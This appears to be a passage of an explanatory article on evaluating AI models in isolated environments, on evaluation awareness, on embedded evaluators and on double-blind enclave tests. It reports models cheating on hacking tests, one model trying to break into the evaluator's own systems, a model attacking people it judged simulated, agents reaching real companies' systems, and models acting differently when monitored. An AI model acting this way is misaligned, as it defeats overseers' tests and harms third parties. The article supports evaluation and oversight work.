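| Online resource | Offline substitute | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Software libraries | A store with a fixed selection | One missing library can stop the task |
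| Search and documentation | Saved pages with a local search tool | A small selection may point to the answer |
| Email and cloud services | Simulated services with invented accounts | Crude imitations reveal that this is a test |
| Customers or colleagues | Scripted replies, or another model inside the boundary | A script can't answer an unexpected question |
| Targets for hacking tests | A private network of virtual machines | It may lack the clutter and active defenders of a real network |

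AISI tested how far seven models could carry a multi-step attack on two purpose-built networks, known as cyber ranges.

Small gaps in the substitutes add up. Suppose a task needs ten libraries, and each has a 98% chance of being in the store. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all ten are there is about 82%. Nearly one such task in five would be impossible as designed, and a score that counted those failures against the model would understate its ability.

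The sandbox should therefore answer failed requests itself and record them. If a model requests a missing library, the sandbox replies "not found", and staff can later decide whether to add the library and repeat the run. Without this reply, the request might trip the alarm for attempted outside contact and end the session.

A missing tool may also provoke cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that in one test, which a mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. An air gap would have blocked the outside service, but a model can also cheat by altering files on the host. AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, and its counts are lower bounds because its detection program may have missed some cases.

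According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), evaluators have commonly allowed internet access to measure the most that a model can do. AISI reconsidered the design of its tests and test environments after its incident. Evaluators who remove internet access from a test need to know how much of a model's ability the test no longer measures. One way to estimate this is to run an older, less capable model with and without the internet and compare the scores. The difference is only a rough guide, because a stronger model may make better use of the web.

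Computing time is another constraint. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones, and that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At 2,000 tokens a second, 300 million tokens would take almost 42 hours. An evaluator who can rent machines can split the work among many of them for a weekend. A small group with one isolated cluster has to wait, or use fewer tokens and report a score that is probably too low.

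AISI acknowledges that budgets of this size are a practical problem for many evaluators. It offers a free tool that keeps running the tests whose results are still uncertain and stops the others early. This should help isolated laboratories too, though it won't pay for their hardware or the staff time needed to build offline copies. Evaluators also often have little time before a release. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small group could easily spend most of a week finding out which software libraries it had failed to copy to the isolated system.

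### Behaviour when nobody seems to be watching

The hardest of these questions is whether the model would behave the same way if it believed that nobody was watching. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) separates a model's tendency to cause harm from its capabilities. Suspicion of a test matters more when measuring tendencies, because a model that suspects its honesty is being tested can pass by being honest only during the test, while a model that suspects it is taking a chemistry exam still has to know the chemistry.

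Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now very common in some tests. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show that testing the model in an isolated room is pointless.

The figure doesn't measure the effect of isolation. A model that only answers questions can't detect that its host is offline, so its clues come from the wording of the questions and any standing instructions. An agent with tools can also discover that no outside site responds, or that every email account was created on the same recent day. Isolation may well make such an agent more suspicious, but AISI's result doesn't show by how much, and connecting the host to the internet wouldn't make an artificial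 question sound natural.

A model may also consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. To correct a result, an investigator needs to know at least the direction of the error.

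Interpreting the 96% figure also requires knowing how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of real conversations, suspicion would be nearly as common there as in tests, and its conduct in tests might be a reasonable guide to its conduct in ordinary use. If the rate were 5%, suspicion would be about 19 times as common in tests, and good behaviour in tests would be much weaker evidence.

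Analysing only the trials in which the model showed no suspicion is impractical, because only about 40 of every 1,000 trials would remain. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, an investigator could be 95% confident only that its rate of bad behaviour in such trials was below about 7%. Those trials might also be unusual in other ways, such as being easier.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can make a model behave worse as well as better. After AISI's incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence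 even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for an isolated terminal, because a model that does harm whenever it can convince itself that nothing is real is dangerous, particularly if it is bad at telling what is real.

Evaluators have sometimes given models false information about whether they have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. The tests' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the open internet. At a properly isolated terminal, the same instructions would be true. The model would still have little reason to believe them, but if it guessed wrong about what is real, its actions couldn't reach a stranger's computer.

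An investigator can partly test whether being observed affects a model's behaviour by changing one clue at a time. The instructions might say in half the sessions that a person will read every reply, and in the other half that nobody will. If behaviour differs, the model's conduct depends on what it believes about observers. AISI has found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. If behaviour doesn't differ, the model may be consistent, or it may not have believed either statement. A colleague with access to the model's internal activity could use a steering vector to try to weaken its sense of being tested, then repeat the trial. None of these trials reproduces real use, so a cautious investigator would conclude from good behaviour at a terminal only that the model behaves well under those conditions.

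### When an outsider asks the questions

When the investigator comes from another organisation, the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the investigator wants to keep the test questions secret, because the questions lose much of their value if they might end up in training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that sensitive tests usually require either the evaluator to hand over the questions or the developer to hand over the weights.

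One compromise is a clean room, where the evaluator uses an isolated terminal in the developer's building. The weights stay where they are, and the evaluator can have deep access under supervision. Charnock and colleagues list on-site review rooms, escorts and staff screening among precautions that other industries use routinely. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format".

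A clean room protects the questions less well, because the evaluator types them into the developer's equipment and the recorder keeps a copy. Evaluators could bring their own recorder and take it home, but the developer would want to check it for stolen weights and would then see the questions. In practice, the evaluator relies on a contract to protect them.

In a second arrangement, evaluators work among the developer's staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident. They couldn't question the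 model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Embedded evaluators can learn things that no terminal will show, such as whether staff respond to alerts or whether the network diagram is accurate. That would reduce the need to trust a developer's word about what else a cluster connects to. They also see more of the developer's secrets, sometimes by accident. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a waiting period before they work for a competitor. It also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. None of these measures keeps test questions secret from the host company.

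| Arrangement | Developer's weights | Evaluator's questions | What it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to a clean room | Stay in the developer's building | Exposed unless the developer keeps its promises | Close study of one model |
| Embedded staff | Stay in place, but evaluators see other secrets | Exposed in the same way | Checking the developer's systems and habits |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted in use | Encrypted in use | Running a fixed set of secret questions |

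### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read and whose software outsiders can verify. According to Trask and colleagues, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to produce a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops.

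In a process called attestation, the enclave computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the list of hashes to show what it is running. A user sends a fresh random number for the enclave to include in the signed list, which proves that the list is new. The user then compares the hashes with those of software they trust, ideally software they have built themselves from public code.

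The double-blind procedure uses these abilities to protect two parties from each other:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and any code for analysing the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed hashes and check them.
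4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to practise with.
5. Each uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. Either may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code. The enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
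7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

The sixth step lets each side approve code it can't read, which neither would normally do. Developers usually keep secret how they combine operations, but the individual operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, are public. If the hidden code can use only harmless operations, the evaluator doesn't need to know their order.

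The first trial, in 2024, involved Anthropic and AISI. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and a five-row sample of a public biology dataset, so nothing in it was secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two pilots with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights it doesn't publish. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software that coordinated the pilots. Its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the evaluators as AVERI, a research institute that specialises in checking AI systems, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

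AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, from a reserve kept by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a local context. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or replies. Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at under 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

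The hardware's guarantee holds only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together against the user. In the pilots, Google owned the model, rented out the machine and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators depended on Google for much of the evidence that they could trust it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google. An independent cloud company and verifier would make the arrangement considerably stronger.

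Two further gaps weakened the checks. Nobody could inspect or restrict all of Gemini's code, because rewriting it to use only public operations would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash, and the chip's lowest-level software is secret, as it is on any such machine. The pilots used a single graphics processor. The largest models will need many linked enclaves, which the team plans to try next.

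### Why an enclave doesn't confine the model

An isolated terminal has to stop a system from reaching outside networks, whereas an enclave is designed to stop people from seeing what is inside it. The enclaves in the pilots ran on Google's cloud and received the weights and questions over network connections. The rule that hidden code may not send data out restricts the model somewhat, but it is enforced by software, and a capable model might find a flaw in it. Encryption also would not have stopped a recipe or an argument for breaking a rule from reaching AVERI's staff, who read and graded the replies.

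Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could one day help with dangerous models. If a model tampered with its sandbox or weights, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. That would require the enclave to keep checking itself. The attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so it might not detect a change that a model later made in memory. It also shows only that the approved software is running, and that software can have flaws.

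Encryption can make containment harder because security staff can't see inside an enclave from outside. Any monitor has to run within the enclave, with both parties' approval. An evaluator who promises not to look at the weights also gives up most of the inspection methods that make an isolated host attractive.

A laboratory that needs both secrecy and confinement can put the enclave on a host with no outside connection. Staff would carry in the encrypted weights, the questions and the manufacturer's certificates on discs, and the evaluator would check the signed hashes at the terminal. The pilots relied on Google's online verification, which wouldn't work there, so the evaluator would need a way to verify the chip offline. The laboratory would still need the gateway, the recorder and the limits on replies.
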